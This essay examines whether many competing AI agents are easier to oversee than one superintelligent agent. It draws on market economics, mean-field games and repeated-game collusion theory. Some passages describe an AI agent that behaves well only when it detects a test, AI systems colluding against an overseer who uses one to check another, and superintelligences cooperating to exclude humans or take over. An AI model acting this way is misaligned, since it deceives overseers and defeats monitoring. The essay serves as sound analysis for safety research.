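# Many AI agents or one: does an economy of AI systems pose less strategic difficulty than a single agent?

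## The claim and what "strategic difficulty" means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, writing and running code, placing orders or spending money. For a long time, most writing about the safety of such systems imagined a single agent, far more capable than any human, whose makers had one chance to give it the right goals. Another picture has many agents, from different makers and working for different people, that trade with one another and compete for work. Writers on AI safety call a world *unipolar* if one AI system holds decisive power and *multipolar* if several or many hold it. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. People disagree about which of these worlds would be easier to manage, and much of the disagreement is about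 what it means for an agent to be strategic.

A strategic agent chooses its actions by considering how others, including its overseers, will respond. Poker players and good tax lawyers do this, but spam filters don't.

The strongest version of the claim for a multipolar world compares a lone agent with the same agent in an economy of a million others. A lone agent more capable than its overseers can accurately model what they check, what alarms them, and how long they take to react. It can then behave in whatever way passes the checks, and nothing else around it is strong enough to interfere. In the economy, the agent can't model all the others, its choices barely affect the overall outcome, and any plan against the overseers has to get past rivals about as capable as itself. On this view, such an economy should show the regularities economists already know from human ones, so the tools of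 economics are enough and nobody needs a theory of what goes on inside each machine.

Much of the reasoning behind this comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to the assumption that a system of superintelligent agents would act as one agent. He argues that each member may consistently pursue its own goals without the group pursuing any single goal. Drexler (2018) made the point about rivals more concretely in a talk with the same title. An AI system that plans to take over the world must, among other things, overthrow the government of China, and it must succeed the first time, against surveillance and AI whose strength it doesn't know. Drexler thinks an intelligent system would not recommend the attempt. This is a fair argument about an agent among near-equals, but it assumes that near-equals exist, so it will do little to persuade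 someone who expects one system to pull far ahead of the rest.

### Why one strategic agent is hard to deal with

Suppose a town has only one garage, and its mechanic tells a car owner who knows nothing about gearboxes that the repair will cost $2,000. The owner can't get a second opinion or take the car anywhere else.

The council, worried about padded bills, sends inspectors who pose as customers. Padding a bill earns the mechanic an extra $300 if it goes unnoticed and costs $2,000 if it is caught. If the mechanic can't tell inspectors from customers, padding pays only when 300(1 − *p*) is greater than 2,000*p*, where *p* is the share of inspectors among the visitors. This is true only when *p* is below about 13 percent, so a fairly modest rate of inspection is enough to deter padding.

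If the inspectors all arrive in the council's white cars, the mechanic can write an honest bill for every white car and pad all the others. The inspection record will then be spotless, exactly as an honest mechanic's would be, so the council could run a thousand more inspections without learning which sort of mechanic it has. Overseers face the same problem with an AI agent that can tell a test from real work and has some reason to behave differently in the two.

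A second garage helps with both problems. The owner can compare quotes and go elsewhere. The second mechanic also inspects the gearbox and has a business reason to say that it is fine. This assumes that the two mechanics aren't colluding.

Economists would call the car owner a *principal*, the person or body for whom an agent ought to act. The agent knows things the principal doesn't and may want something different, and the principal loses value as a result. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies these ideas to AI agents that scheme, or secretly pursue their own goals. It uses the term *agency loss* for the gap between what the principal intended and what the system did. The paper covers AI agents that delegate to other AI agents as well as people who delegate to them. This makes the strong form of the claim harder to defend, because an economy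 of agents contains a great many such relations, and each can cause agency loss.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks economists have not found that the loss grows with the agent's ability. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, lists what they have found to make agency harder: the agent's knowledge and actions are hidden from the principal and from other agents, outcomes are noisy, the parties are impatient or dislike risk, the principal can threaten more extreme outcomes, agents are more nearly unique, and agents can coordinate more easily. The list does not include smarter agents. He points out that models of agency usually assume perfect rationality and still tend to yield limited losses. He also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers would do worse if the candidates were cleverer.

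The point about rationality is weaker than it looks. In a standard model of this kind, the modeller lists every action open to the agent, and the principal designs a contract knowing that list. However rational the agent is, it can't do something the principal never thought of, and such unforeseen actions are a large part of what people fear from a very capable machine. Hanson's list is more useful than the inference he draws from it. Having more agents makes the principal's problem easier on one item, uniqueness, because any agent can be replaced, but harder on another, coordination, because each agent has others to coordinate with.

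One argument on the other side is that a single agent has only one set of goals to get right. In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, Akbir Khan and Robert Kirk (2022) compare an AI system that goes on learning after release to a child who starts school. Keeping the child on the right path in a class of one is a different job from doing so in a class of thirty, with its private slang, fights and bad influences. They worry partly about imitation. In their hypothetical example, a system whose goals are very nearly right sees another produce more energy with some harm to the environment, judges the difference small enough, and copies it. After this happens a few times, both have drifted a long way. The only evidence they cite for this is that prompts alone can turn a helpful language model toxic.

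Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on what "getting it right" requires. Say that any one agent has a 90 percent chance of ending up with acceptable goals, and that the chances are independent. One agent is then a 90 percent bet. If thirty agents must all be acceptable, the chance falls to about 4 percent. If it is enough that most of them are, because the majority can restrain the rest, the chance rises above 99.9 percent. So the number of agents can make the position much worse or much better on the same assumption about each of them. (Independence is a generous assumption for agents that share a model or training data.)

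### Three senses of difficulty

People who argue about whether many agents are "easier" than one often mean different things by the word. Here, *strategic difficulty* means how hard strategic behaviour makes it for agents inside a system to act, for an outside observer to predict the system, or for a principal to get a wanted result from it. A system can be hard in one of these ways and not at all hard in another, as a small example from game theory shows.

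A *game*, in the technical sense, is any situation you can describe by listing the players, the actions each can take, and what each player gets from every combination of actions. For example, two fishing firms share a bay, and each has handed its daily decisions to an AI agent that pursues only its owner's goal, profit. Each agent can hold back or fish hard. The table gives each firm's profit for the season in millions, with firm A's first.

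| | B's agent holds back | B's agent fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A's agent fishes hard** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's agent holds back, A's agent gets 3 by fishing hard and 2 by holding back. If B's agent fishes hard, A's agent gets 1 by fishing hard and nothing by holding back. Fishing hard is better either way, and B's agent can reason in the same manner. Both fish hard and each firm earns 1. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone, and it is the only one in this game if the agents play once. (The game is the well-known prisoner's dilemma in working clothes.)

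The choice is easy for the agents. Each has a best action that doesn't depend on what the other does, so neither needs a model of its rival, and an observer who knows the table can confidently predict the outcome. The owners have a problem, though. Both would prefer the payoff of 2 they could have had, but neither can get it by building a more faithful or cleverer agent, because their agents are already faithful and play correctly.

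The answers can also be reversed. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move with probability one third, so no observer can predict the next round better than chance. But a café owner who charges a dollar a round still knows the evening's takings once the number of rounds is fixed.

The distinction matters because the strong form of the claim moves from one sense of difficulty to another without much notice. Even if no member of a large economy can outguess the rest, and economists can therefore predict prices and quantities rather well, it doesn't follow that anyone likes them. That needs a separate argument about whose interests the competition serves. A lone agent can also pose a difficulty without being hard to predict, since its overseers might know exactly what it will do and be unable to stop it.

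*Collusion* is cooperation among agents against the interest of a party that relies on their acting separately. The fishing table also describes two sellers who can each charge a high price (hold back) or undercut the other (fish hard). If the sellers' agents find a way to keep both prices high, the sellers benefit at their customers' expense. The same restraint would rescue the fishing firms, but here it counts as collusion because the customers were relying on the sellers to compete. An overseer who uses one AI system to check another is in the customers' position, because the overseer relies on the two systems acting separately.

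### One agent, a few, and very many

"Many agents" covers situations that have little in common, and the usual tools change as the number grows.

If one agent dominates, the outcome depends on its goals rather than on a balance of forces among agents. Making it safe mostly means getting those goals right before it becomes too powerful to correct.

With a few agents, game theory applies directly. The analyst can list the players and work out how each responds to the others. Coalitions matter a great deal at this scale. If three agents have strengths of 5, 3 and 3, the strongest can beat either of the others alone but loses to the two together. Whether it comes to dominate therefore depends on whether the weaker two see the danger and trust each other enough to act on it.

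Tracking how each agent responds to every other becomes impractical with very many agents, because the number of possible outcomes grows too quickly. Two agents with two actions each give a table of four cells, ten agents give 1,024, and a hundred give more than 10^30. Market models instead have each agent respond separately to a price. Evolutionary models follow the share of the population that uses each strategy and let the more successful strategies spread. Both leave out the strategic relations between particular agents, so they are good simplifications only when those relations are unimportant.

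The scale is continuous, and it isn't always obvious where a situation falls on it. A million running copies of one model, all owned by one company, might count as a million agents or as one. A commenter on Ngo's post *AGIs as collectives* doubts that there is a real boundary between a single AI and multiple AIs. The claim that economics suffices is about the far end of the scale, so evidence about three or four agents in a market does not bear on it directly.

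### Who has held which view

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unipolar outcome a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He argues that an AI project with a large enough lead might well create one. In a separate chapter on multipolar scenarios, he considers what would happen to human wages and employment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has been the firmest opponent of the view that many AIs would pose less difficulty than one. In late 2008 he and Hanson debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. They did not settle the question, and the debate has since been collected as a book. In Hanson's later account, Yudkowsky had feared that a small and obscure AI might take over the world after one weekend, and Hanson had replied that innovation has nearly always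 been incremental and spread across many industries and places. Yudkowsky has also argued that twenty superintelligences with quite different goals would do better by cooperating with one another than by fighting, that they could secure the bargain by reasoning about each other's code, and that humans would be left out because they can't reason about code in this way. On this view, humans could in effect face a single agent even if there were twenty AIs.

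Hanson's own position relies more on institutions than on the number of agents. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer law to values*, compares a future among very capable robots to choosing a foreign country to retire in. A sensible person would care much more about whether the inhabitants respect property and keep the peace than about their values. However, the robots must use the same law among themselves as they use with people, which is a demanding condition. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that trade, contract and law work between strangers so long as each side knows what equilibrium behaviour to expect and can translate the other's language. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* also prefers many players, and describes civilization as a superintelligence that already exists and serves human interests.

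Drexler comes closest to stating the claim in a form engineers might use. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his 2025 restatement of the argument, recommends splitting large tasks among competing AI systems that propose, criticise and carry out plans while people choose between them. He argues that many diverse systems would find it hard to collude. He doesn't think this makes the world safe in general; in the 2018 talk, the danger he put first was instability, including arms races between states.

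The AI researcher Richard Ngo's position is harder to classify. His *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* separates eight propositions that people tend to defend or attack together (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Some of them support opposite conclusions. Training agents together may lead them to deceive and seek power, as competition perhaps did in human evolution, but it may also make new safety techniques possible. Ngo doubts one of the standard worries about a multipolar world, because he has seen little convincing explanation of why many AI systems with the right goals would together produce a catastrophe. Yet he expects developers to copy any successful AGI many times and have the copies work together, and in the discussion under the post he notes that one can trust a single system not to work against its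 user without being confident about a thousand copies working together.

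## Why agents in a large market can stop being strategic

The best theoretical case for preferring a thousand agents to one comes from the economics of markets. In *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode* (1983), the economist Gérard Debreu dated the birth of mathematical economics to 1838, when Augustin Cournot published a book that included a model of sellers who choose how much to produce. Cournot's model is still the quickest way to see why an agent with many competitors might gain almost nothing from strategy.

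### One seller, two sellers, a hundred

Several sellers offer the same good, say hours of computing time. Each hour costs 10 to supply. The price is 100 minus the total number of hours on sale, so if 60 hours are on sale, each hour sells for 40. The sellers choose their quantities at the same time, and each tries to maximize its own profit.

A lone seller that offers *q* hours gets a price of 100 − *q* and earns 90 − *q* on each hour after costs. Its profit, *q*(90 − *q*), is largest when *q* is 45, which makes the price 55.

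Now let there be *n* sellers, and write *R* for the total that one seller's rivals offer. That seller's profit is *q*(90 − *R* − *q*), which is largest when

*q* = (90 − *R*)/2.

All the sellers are in the same position, so in the Nash equilibrium each offers the same quantity, and *R* is (*n* − 1)*q*. Putting this into the formula gives *q* = 90/(*n* + 1). Total output is *n* times as much, and the price is

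100 − 90*n*/(*n* + 1) = (100 + 10*n*)/(*n* + 1).

| Sellers | Output of each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 2,025 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 900 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 67 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 10.9 | 0.79 |

Each hour a seller holds back raises the price by 1, however many sellers there are. The output column therefore also shows the most one seller could add to the price by shutting down, if the others didn't react. One of two sellers could raise the price from 40 to 70, but one of a hundred could raise it only from 10.9 to about 11.8.

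Each seller in a large market also has less reason to hold back hours. Selling an extra hour earns the seller the price minus the cost of 10, but it also takes 1 off the price of every hour the seller was already selling. The lone seller, with 45 hours on sale, loses 45 from this price drop, while one of a hundred sellers loses less than 1 and can practically ignore it. A *price taker* is a buyer or seller too small to move the price, who therefore treats it as given.

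A seller also loses less by acting as a price taker as the number of sellers grows. Suppose all *n* sellers are price takers and together offer 90 hours, which brings the price down to 10 and leaves nobody a profit. If one of them recognizes its influence on the price and halves its output, the price rises by 45/*n* and that seller makes a profit of (45/*n*)². This profit is 506 with two sellers, about 20 with ten, and 0.2 with a hundred, where it is roughly 2 percent of a price-taking seller's revenue.

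This calculation doesn't depend on how intelligent the sellers are. A perfectly rational seller among a hundred has no more power over the price than a dim one. That makes the argument unusually attractive for AI, because many safety measures get weaker as agents get more capable. But sellers in Cournot's model can only choose a quantity, so it leaves out options such as sabotaging a rival's data centre, which a clever enough agent would have. Standard principal-agent models similarly leave out actions the principal never thought of.

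The price also depends on how the sellers compete. If they post prices instead of choosing quantities, and each could serve every customer, two sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost, since either can slightly undercut the other and take the whole market. These results assume a single round. Sellers who compete repeatedly have other ways to keep the price up.

### From one market to whole economies

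Cournot's example has one good and convenient numbers, and economists have since proved much more general results.

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, studied consumers who can influence prices by misreporting what they want to buy, for example by understating their demand. They found that an honest report is generally not the best one, but that the gain from misreporting goes to zero as the number of consumers grows if the economy either grows by replication or approaches a limit at which prices respond smoothly to small changes in the economy. Replication means that each step adds exact copies of the consumers already there. The smoothness condition matters because in some markets a slight change in demand makes the price jump, and even a very small trader might cause such a jump.

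This result is about individuals, but agents can also form groups. Debreu and Herbert Scarf addressed groups in a theorem they published in 1963. The theorem is about the *core* of an economy, the set of allocations that no group of traders can improve on by withdrawing and trading their original goods only among themselves.

Border (2006), in *Core of a replica economy*, gives a compact statement and proof. Each consumer wants more of every good, prefers a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one, and has preferences without sudden jumps. The economy has a fixed number of types of consumer and grows by replication. Outcomes in which everyone takes prices as given are in the core at any size. As the economy grows, other allocations drop out of the core, and any allocation that survives every replication is one that some set of prices would support. (Strictly, these are "quasi-equilibria",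 a slightly weaker notion.)

The proof also shows why the number of traders matters. If no prices support an allocation, some mix of traders could do better by leaving to trade among themselves, for example three of one type for every five of another. That group can't form in an economy with only two traders of each type, because it needs at least five of one type. How fast the core shrinks as traders are added depends on the economy. Debreu proved that in well-behaved cases the distance from the price-taking outcome falls in proportion to 1/*n*, but Lloyd Shapley had shown that it can fall arbitrarily slowly.

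Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, objected that replication needs far more traders of each type than there are types, which he thought far from economic reality. He instead modelled the traders as points on a line, each with no weight, and let them all differ. In his model, the core and the price-taking outcomes are exactly the same. This equality is false for any finite number of traders, so in a real market it holds only approximately.

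A textbook chapter, *Convergence of the core of a large economy* (2012), concludes from such results that in a large economy "there is no point in behaving strategically". This is about the strongest form of the claim, and it is true of the model, but the only thing a group can do in the model is leave. Suppose all the sellers of computing time agree to charge outsiders a high price. In the model their agreement collapses, because one seller and a few buyers would do better leaving together. But if the sellers can bind one another to the agreement, they are in effect one large trader, and the theorem no longer applies.

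Honesty also depends on the rules of the market. Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, test such rules by asking whether an agent who can't affect the prices would do best by reporting its wishes truthfully. Consider an auction of a thousand hours of computing time. If all the winners pay the same market-clearing price, a small bidder may as well bid what an hour is worth to it, since its bid only determines whether it wins. But if each winner pays its own bid, an agent that values an hour at 50 and expects the cutoff to be 30 should bid just over 30. This is true however many bidders there are, so the second auction fails the test.

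The point has some practical importance because people are already proposing markets of this kind for AI. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests auctions as a way to divide resources fairly among AI agents. If a designer picked the wrong auction, the agents would remain strategic no matter how many took part.

### When only the crowd matters

Prices and traffic both depend on all the agents together but hardly at all on any one of them. A delivery robot picking a route needs to know how many other robots are on each road, but not which ones. *Mean-field games* model situations like this, in which each agent responds only to the distribution of the whole population or, in the simplest cases, to its average.

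To solve a mean-field game, the analyst guesses how the crowd will behave and finds the best strategy for a single agent facing that crowd. If a crowd of agents who all use that strategy behaves as the analyst guessed, the strategy is a mean-field equilibrium. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, 2019) proves that such an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, mainly that an agent's costs don't jump when the population changes slightly. It also proves that the strategy is nearly an equilibrium of the real game with *N* players, because an agent that departs from it can gain only a small amount, which goes to zero as *N* grows.

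This greatly reduces what an agent has to know. As *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* (2015) explains, players in the finite game observe each other, but in the limit they only need to know the distribution of the population. They therefore no longer have to outguess particular rivals. An observer still may not be able to predict the result, because there may be several equilibria. Lacker (2018), in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game*, proved that large finite games approach the mean-field limit even when there are several equilibria, but the equilibria they approach can contain extra randomness.

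Some equilibria of the finite game disappear in the limit, and these matter most for the claim. In a repeated game with a few players, each can threaten to punish anyone who deviates, and such threats can sustain many kinds of arrangements. With infinitely many players, Doncel and colleagues point out, nobody can detect a single player's deviation, so nobody can retaliate. A large crowd would then be safe from conspiracies that depend on threats. In *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, Green reached a similar result for firms, except in markets where extraordinarily precise information is available. That exception looks narrow for human firms, but less so for AI agents on a platform that logs every transaction and lets all of them read the log.

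### Four premises and an economy of AI agents

The case for large markets rests on four premises:

1. Each agent has a small share of the market.
2. Each agent decides separately.
3. Someone enforces property rights, so that an agent can get what belongs to others only by paying for it.
4. There are no *externalities*, which are costs or benefits that an agent's action brings to others and that the agent does not take into account.

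If a few companies supply most of the models in an economy of AI agents, whether shares are small depends on the market. Tomašev and colleagues describe two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. They bid for it, and one pays the other to give way. If millions of assistants book rooms like this, each is a price taker in the market for rooms. But the market for models has only a few sellers, and with four sellers Cournot's formula gives a price of 28, almost three times the cost.

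Aumann acknowledged this limit. He gave General Motors as an example of a trader too large to be anonymous, and suggested that many real markets need a mixed model, with a few large traders and many negligible ones. This model seems right for AI as well, but the reassuring theorems cover only the negligible traders.

A large trader can lose its power if it has a close rival. HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* recounts an example from the economist Benyamin Shitovitz, in which a three-room hotel removes all the market power of a hundred-room hotel with rooms of the same quality. This result depends on the hotels bargaining through separate offers to named guests. If the large hotel posts a high price instead, it can wait for the smaller one to fill up. AI companies mostly sell at posted prices, so the example is probably too optimistic for them unless the smaller supplier can expand quickly.

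An agent with a small share of sales can also hold a large share of the market's information. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* studies producers whose trades can move prices by revealing their private information. When there are few informed producers, honest trading is not in their interest. In a large enough replica of the economy, each producer's information matters less and the problem fades. A company whose model plans purchases for half the buyers in a market might well see demand change before anyone else. More buyers would not reduce that advantage if they all used the same company's model.

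The computing market shows why it matters that agents decide separately. Suppose there are a hundred sellers' agents, but four companies control 25 each, and each company sets its agents' output to maximize their joint profit. The price is then 28, as it would be with four sellers, instead of 10.9. So the *n* in the formula has to count decision-makers, and there may be far fewer of them than agents. It is harder to say whether copies of one model count as separate decision-makers when they work for different owners. Copying does make one of the old assumptions more realistic, since an economy of AI agents could easily contain very many traders of each type, which Aumann doubted of human traders. But the theorem also assumes that each copy pursues its own interest.

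Debreu and Scarf's model assumes that property rights are secure. A group that leaves the economy can use only what its members already own. Nobody in the model steals, cheats or breaks anything, but real agents might. Tomašev and colleagues list vulnerability to adversarial manipulation among the known flaws of existing agents, and an agent's property isn't secure in practice if a trading partner can manipulate it into giving up its budget. They recommend infrastructure such as verifiable credentials, which let an agent prove facts about itself to strangers. They also want the safeguards in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and humans often won't be able to supervise them in real time.

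Someone has to enforce the market's rules, and the enforcer needs enough power to overrule any trader. A large market therefore still has a powerful agent, which runs the courts and doesn't trade. Anyone worried about a single dominant AI system has reason to ask what will happen if governments give that job to an AI.

Externalities are the most awkward of the four, because the smallness that removes an agent's power over prices also removes its reason to care about shared harms. Hammond (1994), in *Four Characterizations of Constrained Pareto Efficiency in Continuum Economies with Widespread Externalities*, analyses harms over which each individual has negligible control, such as greenhouse gas emissions. One agent's restraint makes no noticeable difference to the total, so a self-interested agent won't hold back. Bargaining doesn't help either, because no finite group in an economy of infinitely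 many agents is big enough to change the total. Hammond finds that a tax on the harm, or a market in permits, can allocate a given amount of harm efficiently, but the agents must still decide collectively what that amount should be.

Competition can reduce the net benefit of the computing market if computing harms bystanders, who neither buy nor sell. Suppose each hour does 30 worth of damage to them. The net benefit is what the hours are worth to buyers, minus the production cost and the damage. It is about 1,690 when a lone seller supplies 45 hours, but only about 1,380 when a hundred competing sellers supply 89. Competition removes the lone seller's power over the price, which was harmful, but it also ends the low output that happened to protect bystanders.

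For AI agents, the harm could be instability. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden, severe fall in the stock market. They warn that a crash in a market of AI agents could spread to the human economy if the two are closely connected, and they consider giving the agents a separate currency to partly insulate the human economy. A trader that slightly raises the risk of a crash has no more reason to hold back than one that adds a little methane to the air.

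The four premises concern an agent's dealings with the market, so even when they all hold, the agent may still be dishonest with its own principal. For example, a mechanic in a town with a hundred garages has to charge the going hourly rate, but can still tell a customer that a car needs a repair when it doesn't.

### Whom an efficient market serves

Economists call an allocation *Pareto-optimal*, or efficient, if no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. According to a theorem Debreu describes, any equilibrium in which all agents take prices as given is Pareto-optimal. He also describes the converse theorem, that under further conditions any Pareto-optimal state is an equilibrium at some set of prices. Many states are Pareto-optimal, including some in which one person has nearly everything, and which of them a market reaches depends on what people own when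 trading starts.

*Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (Coles and Hammond, 1993) drops the standard assumption that everyone could survive without trading. It studies an economy of farmers who have the same skills and tastes but own different amounts of land. Some of the farmers starve, even though their markets are perfectly competitive, there are no externalities, and the outcome is Pareto-optimal.

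In an example that fits their model, sixty of a hundred farmers own all the land and the other forty own none. The land can yield 150 rations, more than enough to feed everyone at the one ration each person needs to live. Farming all of it takes the full-time labour of 75 people. The sixty owners work, which leaves jobs for fifteen of the landless, and competition for those jobs holds the wage down to one ration. The other 25 have nothing to offer that anyone needs, and they die. The owners eat an average of 2.25 rations each. Saving the 25 would mean taking food from someone else, so the outcome is efficient by economists' definition.

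The landless farmers have only their labour to sell, and anyone who lives by work that AI agents can do more cheaply might end up in the same position. This could happen even if every agent in the market were a price taker that obeyed the law and served its principal faithfully. More competition among the agents would lower prices, which helps people with money to spend. People with something to trade may still fare unequally. Tomašev and colleagues report early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users.

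Coles and Hammond also compared remedies and found that food subsidies do not raise the share of farmers who survive. A flat payment to everyone, financed by an income tax, can save all the farmers whenever there is physically enough food, and so can redistributing land. If the hundred farmers in the example own equal plots, each eats 1.5 rations, even though labour is then so plentiful that the wage is zero.

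## How many agents can sustain collusion

The sellers in Cournot's market met only once. AI agents that sell computing time might meet every day or every second, and each could remember what the others did last time. In the models Lambson (1985) studied in *Dynamic Behavior In Large Markets For Differentiated Products*, the equilibria of a one-shot market always approach competition as the number of firms grows, but the equilibria of a repeated market need not.

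### Why patient players can sustain almost anything

In a *repeated game*, players play the same game many times and can react to what happened in earlier rounds. In the earlier example of two fishing firms, each firm earns 2 if both agents hold back and 1 if both fish hard. If only one agent fishes hard, its firm earns 3 and the other earns 0.

Now suppose the agents share the bay every season, with no known end, and each one holds back until somebody fishes hard, then fishes hard in every season after that. The first agent to fish hard gains 1 in that season and loses 1 in every later one.

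Whether that is worth doing depends on the *discount factor*, written δ, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A loss of 1 in every later season counts today as

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

This is at least 1 when δ is at least ½, so agents that care at least half as much about next season as about this one will keep the truce. The threat behind the truce is also credible, because once both agents are fishing hard, neither gains by stopping alone.

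The arrangement would break down if the agents knew which season was the last. Both would fish hard in that season because they would have no future cooperation to protect. Restraint in the season before would then gain them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

The truce is one of a great many equilibria. Suppose, for example, that in three seasons out of five both agents hold back, and in the other two A's agent fishes hard while B's holds back. Firm A then averages 2.4 a season and firm B only 1.2. This is a poor deal for B, but it is better than the 1 that B would get if the arrangement collapsed, so B's agent will go along with it if it is patient enough.

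The general result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists knew it informally before anyone published a proof. Fudenberg and Maskin (2008), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, a reprint of their 1986 paper, proved a version for players who discount the future. A payoff is *individually rational* if it is at least as much as the player could secure whatever the others did. Each fishing firm can secure 1. If the players are patient enough, any individually rational combination of payoffs that the game can produce can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. With three or more players, the theorem also requires, roughly, that their interests differ enough for the group to punish one member without hurting everyone else as much. It also assumes that the players know one another's payoffs and see what everyone did.

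This makes the outcome hard to predict. An observer who knows the fishing table can predict what happens in a single season, but over many seasons the same table and the same rational agents are compatible with a well-managed bay, an overfished one, or one in which a single firm takes most of the profit. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, concede that theory identifies the possible equilibria of an industry but does not predict which will emerge. Cleverer agents wouldn't narrow the range, since every outcome in it is already consistent with perfect rationality.

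### How many sellers can hold a high price

*Tacit collusion* is collusion that agents sustain by watching and reacting to each other, without agreeing or sending messages. We can use the market for computing time to see how many sellers can sustain it. The sellers now post prices, and each can serve the whole market. If they competed for only one round, two sellers would be enough to bring the price down to their cost of 10, whereas a monopolist would charge 55.

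Suppose *n* sellers meet repeatedly. They all charge 55 until somebody charges less, after which everyone charges 10 for good. Write *Π* for the monopoly profit. A seller that keeps to the high price earns *Π*/*n* in every round, which is worth

(*Π*/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = *Π*/(*n*(1 − δ)).

If it charges 54.99 instead, it takes the whole market and earns almost *Π*, but only once. Keeping to the high price is therefore at least as good when *Π*/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ *Π*, which simplifies to

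δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

To sustain collusion, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, ten need 0.9, and a hundred need 0.99. These thresholds don't depend on the size of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that extra sellers make collusion harder because each seller gets a smaller share of the market by colluding and can take a larger share from the others by undercutting them.

If the shares are unequal, the smallest seller is the most tempted to cheat, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − *s*, where *s* is its share. Collusion among four sellers, one of which has 5 percent of the market, is as hard to sustain as collusion among twenty equal sellers. Unequal shares usually also reflect differences in cost or quality, which separately make collusion harder.

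Nothing so far fixes the length of a round. It is the time a cheat has before the others can respond, and for machines that may be very short. Let the yearly interest rate be *r* and let sellers change their prices *m* times a year. If interest is the only reason to discount the future, then δ = 1/(1 + *r*/*m*), and the condition on δ becomes a limit on the number of sellers:

*n* ≤ 1 + *m*/*r*.

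At 10 percent interest, this gives:

| Price changes | Most sellers that can collude |
|---|---|
| Yearly | 11 |
| Monthly | 121 |
| Daily | 3,651 |
| Hourly | 87,601 |

An example with a thousand sellers shows why. At 10 percent interest, a permanent income is worth about ten years of that income. A seller that undercuts the rest takes the whole market for one round and earns a thousand rounds of its usual profit. If prices change daily, that is a thousand days of usual profit, or less than three years' worth, and the seller gives up about ten years' worth to get it. If prices change yearly, undercutting brings in a thousand years' worth, so the high price can't last.

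On this arithmetic, customers of fast machine sellers could face a monopoly price even with thousands of sellers to choose from. But the arithmetic assumes that every seller sees every deviation at once. It also gives only the largest number of sellers that could collude, and the number that do may be far smaller. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) examined European merger cases and found that the European Commission treated tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to markets with two roughly equal firms. This is evidence only of what the regulator believed about where firms colluded. Still, firms in many industries can change their prices at least monthly, which on this arithmetic is often enough for 121 of them to collude. If collusion is mostly confined to two firms, something other than impatience probably prevents it in larger groups.

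### When sellers see only the price

One possible explanation is that sellers can't tell when a rival has cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that choose how much to produce and see only the market price, never each other's output. The price also moves with demand, so a low price might mean that a firm overproduced or that demand fell.

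The firms can still collude by settling on a *trigger price*. They restrict output while the market price stays above it. When the price falls below it, they all return to the ordinary Cournot output for a fixed period, then restrict output again. A firm that secretly produces more earns extra profit now but makes such a price war more likely, and the scheme works if the expected loss from that added risk outweighs the extra profit.

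No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium. Every price war follows weak demand, and the firms know this. They still have to carry out the price war, because if low prices didn't trigger one, each firm would have a reason to overproduce.

Green and Porter give an example with numbers close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. A price war has a 2.5 percent chance of starting in any week of collusion, and each war lasts ten weeks. Collusive spells therefore last forty weeks on average, and the firms spend about a fifth of their time in price wars. Collusion survives these wars, but an overseer who saw prices collapse every year might reasonably conclude that it kept failing.

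Price wars make collusion less profitable, and noise can make it impossible if the firms can react quickly. Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved this for two firms in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007). In their model, the firms see a noisy price that depends only on total output and moves without sudden jumps. If they can adjust output often enough, they can't collude at all, even with side payments. In one version of the model, the price level is enough to tell whether the firms are colluding, and collusion still breaks down.

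Suppose cheating lowers the average price by 1, while chance moves the daily price by about 5 in either direction. One day's price is then weak evidence of cheating. Chance moves a hundred-day average by only about 0.5, so cheating would show up clearly. Firms that could change output only once every hundred days could base their price wars on that average.

Firms that can change output daily can't sustain collusion this way. After sixty days of good prices, a firm can see that the average price will probably be high enough to avoid a price war, so it can safely overproduce. After sixty bad days, both firms have a reason to cut back to avoid a war, and each expects the other to bear part of the cost. Knowing this, they both overproduce from the beginning. Judging each day on that day's weak evidence instead sets off so many mistaken price wars that they wipe out the gains from colluding.

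Speed therefore shortens the time a cheat has before the others respond, but it also leaves them with less evidence when they do. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that collusion is most profitable at an intermediate speed. They also credit earlier work by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, in which fast players can still sustain some cooperation if evidence of cheating arrives as occasional sudden shocks.

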